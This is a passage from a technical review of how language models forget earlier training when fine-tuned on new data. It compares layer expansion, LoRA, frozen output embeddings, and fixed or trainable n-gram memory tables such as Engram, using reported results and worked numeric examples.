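Developers can also freeze all the original layers and train only added ones. *LLaMA Pro* (2024) describes a version of Llama-2-7B expanded from 32 layers to 40 by inserting a copy of a layer after every fourth layer. In each copy, the researchers set the last matrix of the attention part and the last matrix of the feed-forward part to zero. The copies therefore added nothing to the vector passing through them, and the expanded model initially made exactly the same predictions as the original. The researchers then trained only the new layers, on 80 billion tokens of Python and mathematics.

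Once training starts, only the first four original layers are certain to produce the same hidden states as before. The later ones keep their weights but receive input that a new layer has altered.

| Score, percent | Llama 2 7B | Expanded model | Code Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five general tests | 58.3 | 58.6 | 46.7 |
| HumanEval | 13.1 | 28.7 | 33.5 |
| MBPP, basic Python problems | 20.1 | 33.2 | 41.4 |

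The expanded model learned a lot of code and kept its general score, while Code Llama's general score was more than 11 points below Llama 2's. But Code Llama trained on 500 billion tokens and became better at code. The expanded model's mathematics data also included scientific papers and web pages, whose English could have acted as replay. It is hard to say how much the frozen layers contributed without a run that trained all of Llama 2 on the same 80 billion tokens.

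A smaller experiment on legal text does include such a comparison. The legal test asked models to identify unfair terms of service.

| Method | Average of five general tests | Legal test |
|---|---|---|
| Train all the original layers | 55.0 | 70.6 |
| Add eight layers, spread through the model | 56.7 | 75.1 |
| Add eight layers at the top | 56.2 | 61.0 |
| Add eight layers at the bottom | 29.4 | 0.8 |
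| LoRA | 58.2 | 65.3 |

Spreading new layers through the model gave better results on both measures than training all the original ones. Adding them at the bottom lowered the HellaSwag score to 26%, about what guessing among four options would give, even though every original layer kept its weights.

Adding layers at the top is an extreme form of freezing the lower ones, because it leaves the hidden states after all 32 original layers unchanged. The expanded model's general average was still about 2 points below Llama 2's, and it scored 39.1% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 46.9% for Llama 2. Adding new layers can evidently make a model's answers worse even when the original layers are unchanged.

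### Low-rank adapters

LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

W + γAB

A has r columns and B has r rows, where r is called the rank, and γ is a scaling constant. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a rank of 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Removing AB restores the original model exactly. But while the adapters are in use, hidden states can change from the first adapted layer upwards, so LoRA doesn't give the same guarantee as freezing the lower layers.

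For its code experiment, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* trained Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python. The general score is the model's average on three tests of common sense and science.

| Tokens of Python | Ordinary: HumanEval | Ordinary: general | LoRA, rank 256: HumanEval | LoRA, rank 256: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 billion | 15.2 | 62.5 | 14.4 | 64.4 |
| 4 billion | 21.8 | 59.9 | 15.9 | 63.6 |
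| 20 billion | 26.3 | 54.5 | 22.4 | 61.7 |

After 20 billion tokens, the LoRA model's general score was 7 points higher than the ordinary model's, but it had learned less code. A fairer comparison is with the ordinary model at 4 billion tokens, when it had learned about as much code as the LoRA model. LoRA's advantage was then only about 2 points, and it had needed five times as much training.

Both methods used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ in this experiment, although LoRA worked best at about ten times the ordinary rate in shorter runs on instructions. Later work has challenged the result. One sweep over learning rates, described in an earlier section, reversed it, and Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less and forgot more when they trained on mathematics.

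Researchers still disagree about how well LoRA prevents forgetting. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) treats its resistance to forgetting as an established finding and offers a theory to explain it. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, describe substantial forgetting with LoRA when models learn several domains. They found that LoRA's updates use far fewer directions than the chosen rank allows. A penalty that spread the updates over more directions lowered average perplexity on Wiki text at every rank they tested from 16 upwards. This is the opposite of what one would expect if LoRA protected earlier text mainly by keeping updates narrow.

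LoRA may also protect earlier text because it normally leaves the output embeddings fixed. Han and colleagues tested this on Korean by training rank-16 adapters with the output embeddings frozen or trainable. They also tried the trainable version with the optimizer setting ε raised to slow the embeddings' drift. All runs used a learning rate of 10⁻³.

| Model and output embeddings | Forgetting, nats | Learning, nats |
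|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, frozen | 0.121 | 0.233 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, free | 2.820 | 0.194 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, free with raised ε | 0.252 | 0.266 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, frozen | 0.062 | 0.321 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, free | 1.018 | 0.319 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, free with raised ε | 0.077 | 0.336 |

Unfreezing the output embeddings multiplied Qwen's forgetting by 23. It also split the matrix that Qwen's input and output embeddings had shared, which could have affected the result. But TinyLlama has separate matrices to begin with, and unfreezing its output embeddings still multiplied forgetting by 16.

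The learning rate probably exaggerates these increases. It was ten times the best rate for ordinary fine-tuning, and *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* recommends training embeddings at a half to a tenth of the adapters' rate because using the same rate for both makes training unstable. The low rank of the updates, however, limits forgetting. TinyLlama forgot far more at this rate without adapters, even with its output embeddings frozen (see the previous section).

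In the Python experiment, LoRA left the embeddings fixed and ordinary fine-tuning did not, so some of LoRA's 2-point advantage could come from the fixed output embeddings. Repeating ordinary fine-tuning with those embeddings frozen would show how much.

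## What does a fixed memory table preserve?

Freezing a layer preserves its old behaviour but also stops it from learning code. A memory table might avoid this trade-off. It holds vectors in millions of rows, the model reads only a few of them for each input, and the rows can stay fixed while the backbone keeps training. If the rows contained much of what a model had learned from English, training on code would leave that part unchanged.

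With fixed rows, the model retrieves the same vectors for a sentence after the code phase as before it. Its prediction may still change, because the backbone may use those vectors differently. The prediction is certain to stay the same only if everything outside the table is frozen too and training has changed none of the rows retrieved for that sentence.

### One lookup in Engram

Engram is a memory table that researchers at DeepSeek and Peking University built into a transformer. It stores information about n-grams, which are runs of n tokens. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes what the model does at each position.

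1. It replaces every token with a standard form, so that "Apple" and "apple" count as the same. This shrinks a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens by 23%.
2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens.
3. It converts each of these n-grams into eight row numbers, using eight hash functions. A hash function is a fixed piece of arithmetic that scatters its inputs across the available numbers.
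4. It fetches the 16 rows and joins them into one vector, e.
5. It multiplies e by two trained matrices to get a key k and a value v, and compares the key with the current hidden state h to compute a gate α.
6. It multiplies v by α, mixes in the results from a few earlier positions, and adds the total to the hidden state.

The gate is

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(k) / √d)

where norm rescales a vector to a standard size, d is the number of entries in it, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model needs a gate because the rows depend only on the last two or three tokens, which can mean different things in different passages. In the researchers' examples, the gate opened most at the end of set phrases such as "Alexander the Great".

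A toy version uses only token pairs and two hash functions, each with its own set of rows. For tokens numbered a and b, the first function gives the remainder after dividing 3a + 5b by 11, and the second gives the remainder after dividing 2a + 7b by 13. Engram's own arithmetic is slightly different. The token numbers are 12 for "ice", 7 for "is", 9 for "return" and 11 for "None".

| Token pair | Row in the first set | Row in the second set |
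|---|---|---|
| "ice is" | 5 | 8 |
| "return None" | 5 | 4 |

Suppose the model has read "By April the ice is" and has to predict "gone". It fetches row 5 from the first set and row 8 from the second. If these rows hold the single numbers 0.6 and 0.8, and the value v is their sum, then v = 1.4. With a gate of 0.75, the table adds 0.75 × 1.4 = 1.05 to the hidden state.

The pair "return None" also reads row 5 in the first set. This is a hash collision, so if training on code changes that row, it also changes the vector fetched for "ice is". The two pairs use different rows in the second set, so half of that vector stays the same. With eight hash functions, two n-grams are very unlikely to share all their rows. But some collisions are unavoidable, because Engram's reduced vocabulary allows nearly 10 billion pairs and far more triples than any table could store in separate rows.

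A table of this kind improves prediction. Cheng, Zeng and colleagues trained two models of 26.7 billion parameters on 262 billion tokens each. The first was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, called experts. The second had fewer experts and a table of 5.7 billion parameters. Held-out loss was 1.634 nats without the table and 1.622 with it. Enlarging the table to 18.5 billion parameters lowered the loss to 1.610.

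The researchers also switched off the table's output in a trained model. The model's score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell to 29% of its original value, while its score on a Chinese reading comprehension test fell only to 93%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the backbone had never run without the table. Still, the model evidently relied on the table for much of its factual recall.

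### Learned addresses

Product-key memory, which Guillaume Lample and colleagues introduced in 2019, finds rows by comparing vectors instead of hashing tokens. The model computes a query from the hidden state and fetches the rows whose keys match it best. Comparing the query with a million separate keys would be slow, so the model splits the query in two and compares each half with its own list of 1,000 half-keys. Each pair of half-keys, one from each list, identifies one row, so 2,000 comparisons are enough to search a million rows. Training updates the half-keys along with the rows.

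Learned addresses let similar phrases share rows, whereas a hash treats "ice is" and "snow is" as unrelated. However, learned addresses can change when the backbone trains. Suppose the query for an English sentence gives row 40 a score of 2.1 and row 41 a score of 2.0, and the model reads only the row with the highest score. If training on code changes the hidden state enough to raise row 41's score by 0.2, the model will read row 41 instead, even if every key and row is frozen. A hashed address can't change this way because it depends only on the tokens.

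### Three meanings of "fixed"

A "fixed" memory table can mean one with fixed addresses, fixed contents or a fixed read-out. *FactorEngram* (2026) divides a table lookup into five operations: finding the address, fetching the rows, adjusting them to the context, converting the result into a suitable form and adding it to the backbone. Fixed addresses concern the first operation, fixed contents concern the second, and the last three make up the read-out.

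Engram's addresses are fixed, but training updates both its contents and its read-out. *TF-Engram* (2026) points out that such a table isn't simply an external database, because it is part of the model's training. To fix the contents as well, a developer would have to stop updating the rows. Even with the same rows and a frozen read-out, the result can change, because the gate depends on the hidden state, which the backbone computes.

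### How the loss can rise while the rows stay fixed

Let θ be the parameters of the backbone and output embeddings, φ those of the read-out, and R(x) all the rows that the model fetches while reading the text x. The model's prediction is then a function of the form

p(next token | x) = f(x; θ, φ, R(x))

The earlier formula for a small change in the parameters then has a separate gradient term for each part:

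rise in loss ≈ g_θ · Δθ + g_φ · Δφ + g_R · ΔR + curvature terms

Fixing the memory table's addresses and contents makes ΔR zero, but doesn't limit Δθ, Δφ, or the curvature terms that involve them. Fixing the rows may even make the backbone change more, since it then has to do more of the learning.

In the toy example, suppose "melting" is the only alternative to "gone". The score of "gone" over "melting" is the backbone's score plus the table's contribution, and σ turns this sum into a probability. For simplicity, assume the gate depends only on the hidden state.

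| Change during the code phase | Rows fetched | Gate | Backbone score | Table's contribution | Loss, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.300 |
| Hidden state drifts and the gate partly closes | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.533 |
| Upper layers drift | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.75 | −1 | 1.05 | 0.668 |
| Only the shared row changes | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.387 |

The rows stay fixed in the second and third cases, yet the loss rises more than it does when training on code overwrites the shared row. The numbers are arbitrary, but they show that the loss depends on more than the rows.

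The output embeddings also lie outside the table, so fixing it would not stop the drift that Han and colleagues found there.

A table can also be useful without containing any learned information. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) describes an image model whose table held random numbers that never changed during training. Its FID (a measure of image quality, where lower is better) was 2.527, compared with 2.426 for a model with a trained table. The read-out and backbone of the random-table model must have learned everything that made its rows useful, so freezing the rows would preserve none of that learning. Language models may depend more on the table's contents, but nobody seems to have repeated this test on text.

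A model can also stop using its table. In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) trained two language models with hashed n-gram tables, and the gates closed in both during pretraining. Deleting the 1.77-billion-parameter table from the larger model changed its held-out loss by less than 0.001 nats. Vollmer later discovered that the training program had not used the intended optimizer, so the result may not hold for other training set-ups. Experimenters should still check that a model is using its table before measuring how much the table preserves.

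### When a prediction can't change

When only the rows can train and everything else is frozen, a model's prediction for a text stays exactly the same if no row that the model reads at any position in the text has changed (Wu, 2026, *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*).

The same text contains the same tokens, so the model looks up the same addresses in the table. The layers below the table are frozen and produce the same hidden states as before. The read-out has the same parameters and receives the same rows and hidden states, so it adds the same vector to the backbone. Every layer above the table then receives the same input as before, and the frozen output embeddings turn the same final vector into the same probabilities. Unlike freezing only the lower layers, this setup protects the whole computation, but it prevents the backbone from learning anything about code.

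The condition applies to the whole text because attention carries information forward from every earlier position. If training on code changes a row that the model reads at the third word, the prediction after the hundredth word may change. Training can change that row if the code contains the same n-gram, perhaps in a comment, or a different n-gram that maps to the same row.

The optimizer can also break the condition. If a developer applies weight decay to the whole table, even rows that are never looked up during training on code will shrink. Wu used no weight decay, and Cheng, Zeng and colleagues used none on Engram's rows.

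Few passages of ordinary length are likely to meet the condition exactly. Wu worked with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model whose built-in table has 320 million rows and supplies 16 rows for each token. Training on seven tasks, one after another, updated 666,747 rows, or 0.21% of the table. A passage of 100 tokens reads rows 1,600 times. If those reads fell on rows at random, the chance of reading at least one updated row would be

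1 − (1 − 0.0021)^1600 ≈ 96%

Real reads aren't random, because common phrases use the same rows again and again. The effect of one changed row among 1,600 reads may also be tiny. But even a small fraction of changed rows is enough to rule out exact preservation for many texts. (The next section looks at how much predictions change when training updates only the table.)

Developers can guarantee that they can recover the original model if they store the changes separately. In *Delta N-gram* (Wu, 2026), the pretrained rows never change, and the model reads each row as the original plus a correction. Deleting the corrections restores the original. The program that adds the corrections uses more precise arithmetic than the original program, so its results differ slightly even when there are no corrections. Wu therefore uses the same program for the model with corrections and for the baseline.

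### Contents from another model

Gradient training never changes the contents of some recent memory tables. *Memory Grafting* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) takes the contents from a larger model that has already finished training. The researchers listed the million most frequent sequences of each length from two to four tokens, 3 million in all. They ran Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on each sequence and stored the hidden state at its last token. This took about three GPU-hours for each table.

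A smaller model then trains from scratch with these vectors as a frozen table. At each position, the model looks up the longest stored n-gram that matches the end of the text so far. The lookup is exact, so two stored phrases can't collide. If nothing matches, the model uses an ordinary Engram table, which is trained. The projections that convert the stored vectors into keys and values are trained as well.

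A model with 2.8 billion trainable parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, averaged 53.9% on nine benchmarks. A model with only an Engram table averaged 52.4%, and a mixture-of-experts model without a table averaged 52.0%. On LAMBADA, which tests last-word prediction, the three models scored 48.2%, 45.2% and 43.0%, respectively.

The paper reports loss only as curves. Training loss was lower than with Engram alone, and it fell further as the frozen table grew from 30,000 entries to 300,000 and then 3 million. Using hidden states from deep layers of the larger model as the vectors sometimes raised the loss, possibly because the smaller model couldn't use them.

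These results show that a model can learn to use a memory table whose contents never change. They don't show whether a model retains what it learned earlier, because each model was trained only once, on one collection of web text, and its backbone and read-out were trained throughout. Cheng, Guan and colleagues suggest that adding entries to such a table could help a model learn new material without forgetting, but they leave this for future work.

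### Contents from counts

*THE COUNT* (Magnusson, Smith and Koh, 2026) introduced COUNT, which fills its table by counting. For each frequent run of up to six tokens in the pretraining corpus, it stores the tokens that most often came next and a score for each. If "ice is" occurs 1,000 times, followed by "melting" 200 times and "gone" 50 times, "melting" scores 0.20 and "gone" scores 0.05. If a token never followed the full run, COUNT uses its score for a shorter run, multiplied by 0.4.

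To turn the scores into a vector, COUNT uses the model's own output embeddings. Let B[w] be the output embedding of token w, S(w | h) the score of w after the run h, and J the number of matching runs of different lengths. The vector is

f = (1/J) Σ_h Σ_w S(w | h) B[w]

where the sums run over the matching runs and their highest-scoring continuations. For "ice is" alone, with these two continuations, f is 0.20 B[melting] + 0.05 B[gone]. The model adds f to the input embedding before the first layer.

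Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with count tables of up to 797 gigabytes. They estimated that an ordinary transformer would need 46% to 89% more computation to reach the same held-out loss.

After training, they also built new tables from mathematical, biomedical and legal texts and combined each with the original, giving the new scores a weight of one quarter. Without any further training, loss on tasks in the matching domain fell in all three cases. Average accuracy improved for mathematics and law, but the biomedical results were mixed.

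Since the backbone doesn't train during a swap, restoring the original table brings back the original model exactly. But someone has to choose the right table for each text. The experiment measured only tasks in the new domains, so it doesn't show how much worse the model became at general text while using the domain table.

COUNT would be less protected if the code phase trained the whole model. The counts could stay fixed, but the output embeddings would change, and so would f. If the embeddings of all the words in a table entry moved by the same vector δ, roughly as the rows for absent words did in the Korean experiments, f would move by δ times the words' total score, averaged over the matching runs. The drift would then affect the model's input as well as its output. Building f from a frozen copy of the output embeddings, used only for that purpose, would prevent this, though nobody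 seems to have tried it.

| Design | Addresses | Contents | Read-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engram | Fixed | Trained | Trained |
| Product-key memory | Learned | Trained | Trained |
| Memory Grafting | Fixed | Fixed for stored phrases, trained for the rest | Trained |
| COUNT | Fixed | Fixed counts, trained output embeddings | Trained scaling |

### Compressors and Gated Linear Networks

Compression programs such as PPM, from 1984, predict text by counting what has followed each recent context, and they give likely continuations short codes. Adding source code to the counts changes predictions for English text only in contexts that also occur in the source code. If "to" follows 300 of 1,000 occurrences of "return" in English, its probability after "return" is 30%. After another 9,000 occurrences in source code, none followed by "to", the probability falls to 3% and the loss on that word rises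 by 2.3 nats.

A fixed count table can at least limit the damage if it contributes directly to the output. Magnusson and colleagues tested a mixture of this kind, in which the final probability of a token w is at least λq(w), where q is the prediction from the counts and λ is a fixed weight. However much the backbone drifts,

−ln p(w) ≤ −ln q(w) + ln(1/λ)

The counts have a weight of 0.1 when mixed in at the output, so a word to which they give a probability of 0.05 can't have a loss above 5.3 nats. This guarantee is weak, and it doesn't apply to words outside the few stored continuations. Mixing in the counts at the output also improved prediction on general text less than COUNT did.

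Gated Linear Networks apply fixed addressing to inputs that don't match exactly. Researchers at DeepMind developed them from methods used in compressors. Each unit has several sets of weights, and a fixed random division of the input space determines which set it uses. Training on one input changes only the selected sets. Similar inputs tend to select the same sets, so the network can generalise, but inputs from different domains may also share sets. The developers reported good retention on sequences of digit-recognition tasks, which are far simpler than predicting English after training on code.

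### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained a backbone on code while holding its memory table fixed and then measured the loss on earlier text. *Mixture of Chapters* (Tibrewal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which trained on instructions instead of code and used a table with learned addresses. The model divides its table into "chapters" and learns which ones to read for each input.

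The researchers pretrained this model and a compute-matched ordinary transformer on 9.6 billion tokens. They then trained both for two passes over instruction data and remeasured their loss on the pretraining text.

| Model | Text loss before instructions | Text loss after | Rise, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 2.86 | 3.06 | 0.20 |
| Model with memory table | 2.79 | 3.20 | 0.41 |

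The model with a table forgot roughly twice as much as the ordinary model and ended up worse at predicting the original text. But its accuracy fell less. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it lost 2.7 points, while the ordinary model lost 6.7. Tibrewal and colleagues conclude that the table helped preserve factual knowledge while the backbone adapted to instructions. They may be right, but the accuracy results are weak evidence because both models started only a few points above chance on ARC-Challenge.

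They also compared freezing the table during instruction training with updating it. The two versions learned the instructions equally well, and their benchmark scores differed by no more than noise. They don't say in the main text whether they froze the table in the run that ended with a text loss of 3.20, so we can't tell from that figure whether fixed contents help.

It is hard to guess how much a fixed table would help in a code phase. Engram's table lowered held-out loss by only 0.012 nats compared with using the same parameters for experts, far less than the 0.08 nats of forgetting in the mildest code result. But switching the table off made the model's factual recall collapse, so the table may hold more knowledge than the small difference in loss suggests.

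A direct test would take a model with a memory table, pretrain it on text, and then train one copy on code with the table frozen and another with the table trainable. It would compare the text losses of these two copies and a model without a table at the same code loss. Switching off the table before and after the code phase would also show whether the backbone still used its rows.

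## What happens when new knowledge is written only into the table?

Several teams have tested the reverse of a fixed table, freezing the rest of the model and training only rows of the table. A prediction can then change only if the model reads a changed row when processing the text. How well this protects earlier knowledge depends on which rows the new data changes, how much it changes them, and which other texts use them.

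### Choosing which rows to train

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, researchers at Meta replaced the feed-forward part of one middle layer in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a product-key memory of a million rows. The model reads up to 128 rows for each token. Training every row the model read for the new data caused more forgetting than training a selected subset of those rows, probably because some rows help with grammar or general knowledge in almost any text.

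The researchers therefore compare how much the new data uses a row with how widely earlier data uses it. They borrow a score from document search, called TF-IDF:

score(i) = (c(i) / C) · ln((B + 1) / (b(i) + 1))

Here c(i) is the number of times the current batch reads row i, and C is the batch's total number of reads. B is the number of background batches, which were 1,000 batches of general web text, and b(i) is how many of them read row i at least once. When the model learned single facts, training updated only the 500 highest-scoring rows at each step.

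Suppose a batch makes 10,000 reads, of which 200 go to row A and 20 to row B. If 999 of the 1,000 background batches also read row A, its score is 0.02 × ln(1001/1000), or 0.00002. If only four read row B, its score is 0.002 × ln(1001/5), or 0.011. Row B is trained and row A probably isn't, although the batch reads row A ten times as often. Few ordinary sentences use row B, so changing it affects few predictions. But a row that holds a rarely mentioned fact can score as high as one that is nearly unused, so rare knowledge gets little protection.

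The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions. The F1 score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, fell by 89% after full finetuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse updates. When they varied the learning rate and other settings, sparse updates still gave the best trade-off between learning new facts and keeping old abilities.

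The optimizer explains part of the difference. The sparse method used plain gradient descent, while full finetuning and LoRA used AdamW. One LoRA run with plain gradient descent scored 0.09 on NaturalQuestions, about 36% below the 0.14 scored by a model that had barely changed. That run also learned less than the sparse method, scoring 0.58 on the new facts against more than 0.7. When all three methods used AdamW, the sparse method still forgot less than the other two.

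### A small model that learned less

Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, repeated the method on Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They added memory tables of 16,384 rows each to three layers and first trained the tables on 50,000 assistant responses so that the model could use them. They then trained selected rows on 60,000 medical exam questions. WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, gives a direct measure of loss on text. The changes in loss below come from the reported perplexities.

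| Method | Medical questions, % correct | Change in WikiText loss, nats | TriviaQA, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4 | – | 25.6 |
| Sparse updates, tables added | 36.9 | −0.03 | 25.2 |
| Sparse updates, tables replace feed-forward parts | 35.4 | +0.23 | 17.9 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | +0.16 | 19.3 |
| Full finetuning | 39.8 | +0.36 | 16.3 |

With added tables, the model kept its old abilities but gained only 2.5 points on the medical questions, compared with 4.6 for LoRA and 5.4 for full finetuning. The gain also depended on the selection rule. The figures in the table come from a rule that compares each row's share of reads in the new batch with its share in the background data. With TF-IDF, the gain was 0.2 points. In an earlier experiment, the same team found that the better rule depended on the training data (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*).

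Replacing the feed-forward layers did more damage than LoRA, even though the later updates were sparse. The replacement removes trained layers before the model is given any medical questions, and the first round of training evidently didn't repair all of the damage.

Gupta and colleagues used only one learning rate each for LoRA and full finetuning. Either method might forget little if training stopped at a gain of 2.5 points, so the results don't show that sparse updates forget less for the same amount of learning. Gupta and colleagues also didn't test the first round of training separately, so the small improvement on WikiText could come from that round.

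### Seven languages and three places to store them

The largest comparison uses a table that was part of the model from the start. Wu taught Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to inflect words in seven languages, one after another: Northern Sami, Navajo, Armenian, Gulf Arabic, Albanian, Macedonian and Amharic. Each task had 5,000 examples. In one version, Wu trained only the table rows that the model looked up for the examples. In another, Wu kept training a single LoRA adapter through all seven tasks. In the third, Wu trained a new adapter for each task and merged it into the backbone before starting the next.

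Wu measured drift in the final hidden state at the end of each prompt, as a percentage of the state's original size. The general inputs were 128 mathematics problems and 64 programming problems. The loss figures are for their reference solutions.

| After seven tasks | Table only | Merged LoRA | Shared LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift on mathematics | 26% | 64% | 97% |
| Drift on code | 15% | 35% | 39% |
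| Change in mathematics loss, nats | −0.01 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Change in code loss, nats | −0.002 | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Average rise in loss on earlier language tasks, nats | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Final accuracy on all seven languages | 56.9% | 69.0% | 65.8% |

Table updates had almost no effect on general loss. The model solved all the programming problems it had solved before, plus four more, but its mathematics score fell from 71 to 68 out of 128. These results cover existing mathematics and code abilities, but Wu didn't measure loss on ordinary English prose.

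Drift and loss can differ because only some directions of movement affect a prediction. If w_y and w_c are the frozen output embeddings of the correct token and a competitor, and e is the change in the final hidden state, the gap between their scores changes by

(w_y − w_c) · e

Moving a hidden state a long way at right angles to w_y − w_c leaves that gap unchanged, while moving it along w_y − w_c can widen the gap and improve the prediction. Shared LoRA moved the hidden states for mathematics furthest and still lowered the loss on the reference solutions. But it also cut the number of problems solved from 71 to 32, largely because the scoring program could no longer find a final answer in many outputs.

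### When successive changes cancel

Table updates caused 25% drift on mathematics after the first task. It stayed between 21% and 26% over the next six tasks, while drift under shared LoRA rose from 46% to 97%.

To explain the difference, Wu adds up the changes from each task. If v_j is the change in a hidden state during task j, the total change e is the sum of all the v_j, and its squared length is

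|e|² = Σ |v_j|² + 2 Σ v_a · v_b

where the second sum runs over every pair of tasks. Take two changes of length 10. If they point the same way, the total is 20. At right angles they give 14.1, and in opposite directions they cancel completely.

On mathematics inputs, |e|² for the table was only 14.5% of the sum of the squares of the individual changes, compared with 40% for merged LoRA and 56% for shared LoRA. If the table's seven changes had all been at right angles to one another, they would have produced 69% drift instead of 26%. Each task therefore moved the hidden states substantially, and later tasks moved them much of the way back.

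Wu describes this as a bounded excursion. The evidence for a bound comes from only one task order and one random seed, and the identity allows later changes to add up as easily as cancel. The seven tasks were also similar in form, which may have made cancellation more likely. If every task moves the same few rows towards similar values, most of the movement happens during the first task.

### Interference between stored tasks

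The table protected general inputs much better than it protected the languages the model had just learned. Between the end of each task's training and the end of the sequence, the hidden states for that task's test words drifted by an average of 39% with the table, 38% with shared LoRA and 30% with merged LoRA. Loss on those tasks rose by almost the same amount with the table and with shared LoRA, and by about half as much with merged LoRA. Across the 18 combinations of task and method, the rank correlation between a task's own drift and its rise in loss was 0.85. Drift on mathematics and code did not track forgetting in the same way.

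This is because the language tasks used some of the same rows. Each task shared between 1,277 and 4,911 rows with earlier tasks, some through hash collisions and some because the same short sequence of tokens occurred in both. All seven tasks used the same prompt format, so every example read the rows for that format's fixed wording.

Suppose training on Navajo moves one of these rows from 0.2 to 0.5, and training on Armenian then moves it to 0.1. The model now reads 0.1 when it answers the next Navajo question, even if the Armenian data contains no Navajo words. It may never read that row for a mathematics problem in a different format, so its prediction for that problem stays the same.

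This effect appeared soon after the model read the table, at its second layer. By the ninth layer, hidden states had drifted by 31% on the learned languages but only 4% on mathematics.

The table-only version also learned the hardest languages poorly. Immediately after training, it answered 13 of 64 Northern Sami questions correctly, compared with 31 or 32 for the LoRA versions, and 6 of 64 Navajo questions, compared with 23. Its average accuracy on earlier languages later fell by 7.3 points, close to merged LoRA's 7.0, but it had less accuracy to lose. Loss is therefore a more informative measure here, and it shows that the table-only version forgot nearly twice as much as merged LoRA.

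Wu found a similar pattern after adding an empty table to Llama-3-8B. Drift on general inputs was only 5% to 7%, but loss on earlier languages rose by 0.69 nats. It rose by 0.46 nats with merged LoRA, which had trained on more examples.

### A patch that can be removed

In the follow-up study, Delta N-gram, Wu leaves the pretrained table intact and puts all changes in a separate patch. A network with 4.1 million parameters, called the writer, determines what goes into the patch. Wu trained the writer, on 100 million tokens of ordinary text and code, to store whatever would help the frozen model predict the next part of a document. Once trained, the writer can update the patch without computing gradients.

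For each time a block of text reads a row, the writer produces a target v and a gate β between 0 and 1. If the block reads the row n times, its correction Δ changes as follows:

w = (1/n) Σ β

A = (1/n) Σ βv

new Δ = (1 − w)Δ + A

Suppose a row holds the single number 0.6 and has a correction of 0.2, so the model reads 0.8. A new block reads the row twice, and the writer gives targets of 1.0 and 0.4 with gates of 0.5 and 0.1. The average gate, w, is 0.3, and the average of gate times target, A, is 0.27. The new correction is therefore 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.27 = 0.41, and the model now reads 1.01. Deleting the correction restores 0.6.

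The new correction always lies between the old one and a weighted average of the targets, so repeated writing can't push it beyond the largest target. This requires averaging the gates over the n reads. If the rule summed them instead, twenty reads with gates of 0.25 would give a w of 5 and multiply the old correction by −4, and repeating this would make the correction grow without limit.

Wu wrote all 35,000 examples from the seven language tasks into one patch, one at a time. The plain writer processed each example with the original model. A second version, the delta writer, used the model with the current patch applied. Both finished without numerical failure.

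| | Table trained with gradients | Plain writer | Delta writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after seven tasks, of 448 | 255 | 125 | 129 |
| Change on earlier languages after learning, points | −7.3 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Drift on mathematics | 26% | 42% | 40% |
| Drift on code | 15% | 24% | 23% |

The small changes after learning are weak evidence of good retention because the patch had stored little. Writing a task's examples lowered overall accuracy on that task, by 12 answers out of 448 with the plain writer and 7 with the delta writer. Even on examples already in the patch, the model answered only 23% correctly with the plain writer and 25% with the delta writer. With gradient training, the model answered twice as many test questions correctly using the same table, so the table's size can't explain the failure.

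The patch did store something useful about news articles. After the plain writer had processed a report of an event, the model's loss on a later report of the same event was 0.068 nats lower than with an empty patch. Much of this benefit was general, since the loss was only 0.024 nats lower than with a patch made from an unrelated report. After the writer had processed 16 more unrelated articles, the advantage was 0.063 nats over the empty patch and 0.013 nats over the patch from an unrelated report.

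The model did much worse on questions about long conversations. With a conversation stored in the patch, the model replied "No information available" to every question. With the conversation in its prompt instead, it scored 56.8 out of 100. Wu found a likely cause, which is that the writer had never changed the rows the model reads just before it begins an answer. Those rows depend on the fixed tokens at the end of the prompt, which never occur in the conversations. Attention could still bring in information from rows read earlier in the question, but the writer had not trained on questions that required this.

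### Eight rows behind most early drift

Because each change belongs to a known row, Wu could trace the unusually high drift on mathematics to specific rows. With the plain writer, the drift at the second layer was 188%, and almost all of it came from eight rows.

Every mathematics prompt ended with "Solution:" and a line break, and every language example contained "Input:" and a line break. The table looks up pairs of tokens, so the prompts and examples both used the same eight rows for a colon followed by a line break. Each of those rows received 35,000 writes, and the corrections grew to between 4 and 12 times the size of the pretrained rows. This was possible because the update rule limits a correction by the size of its targets, which can be much larger than the original row.

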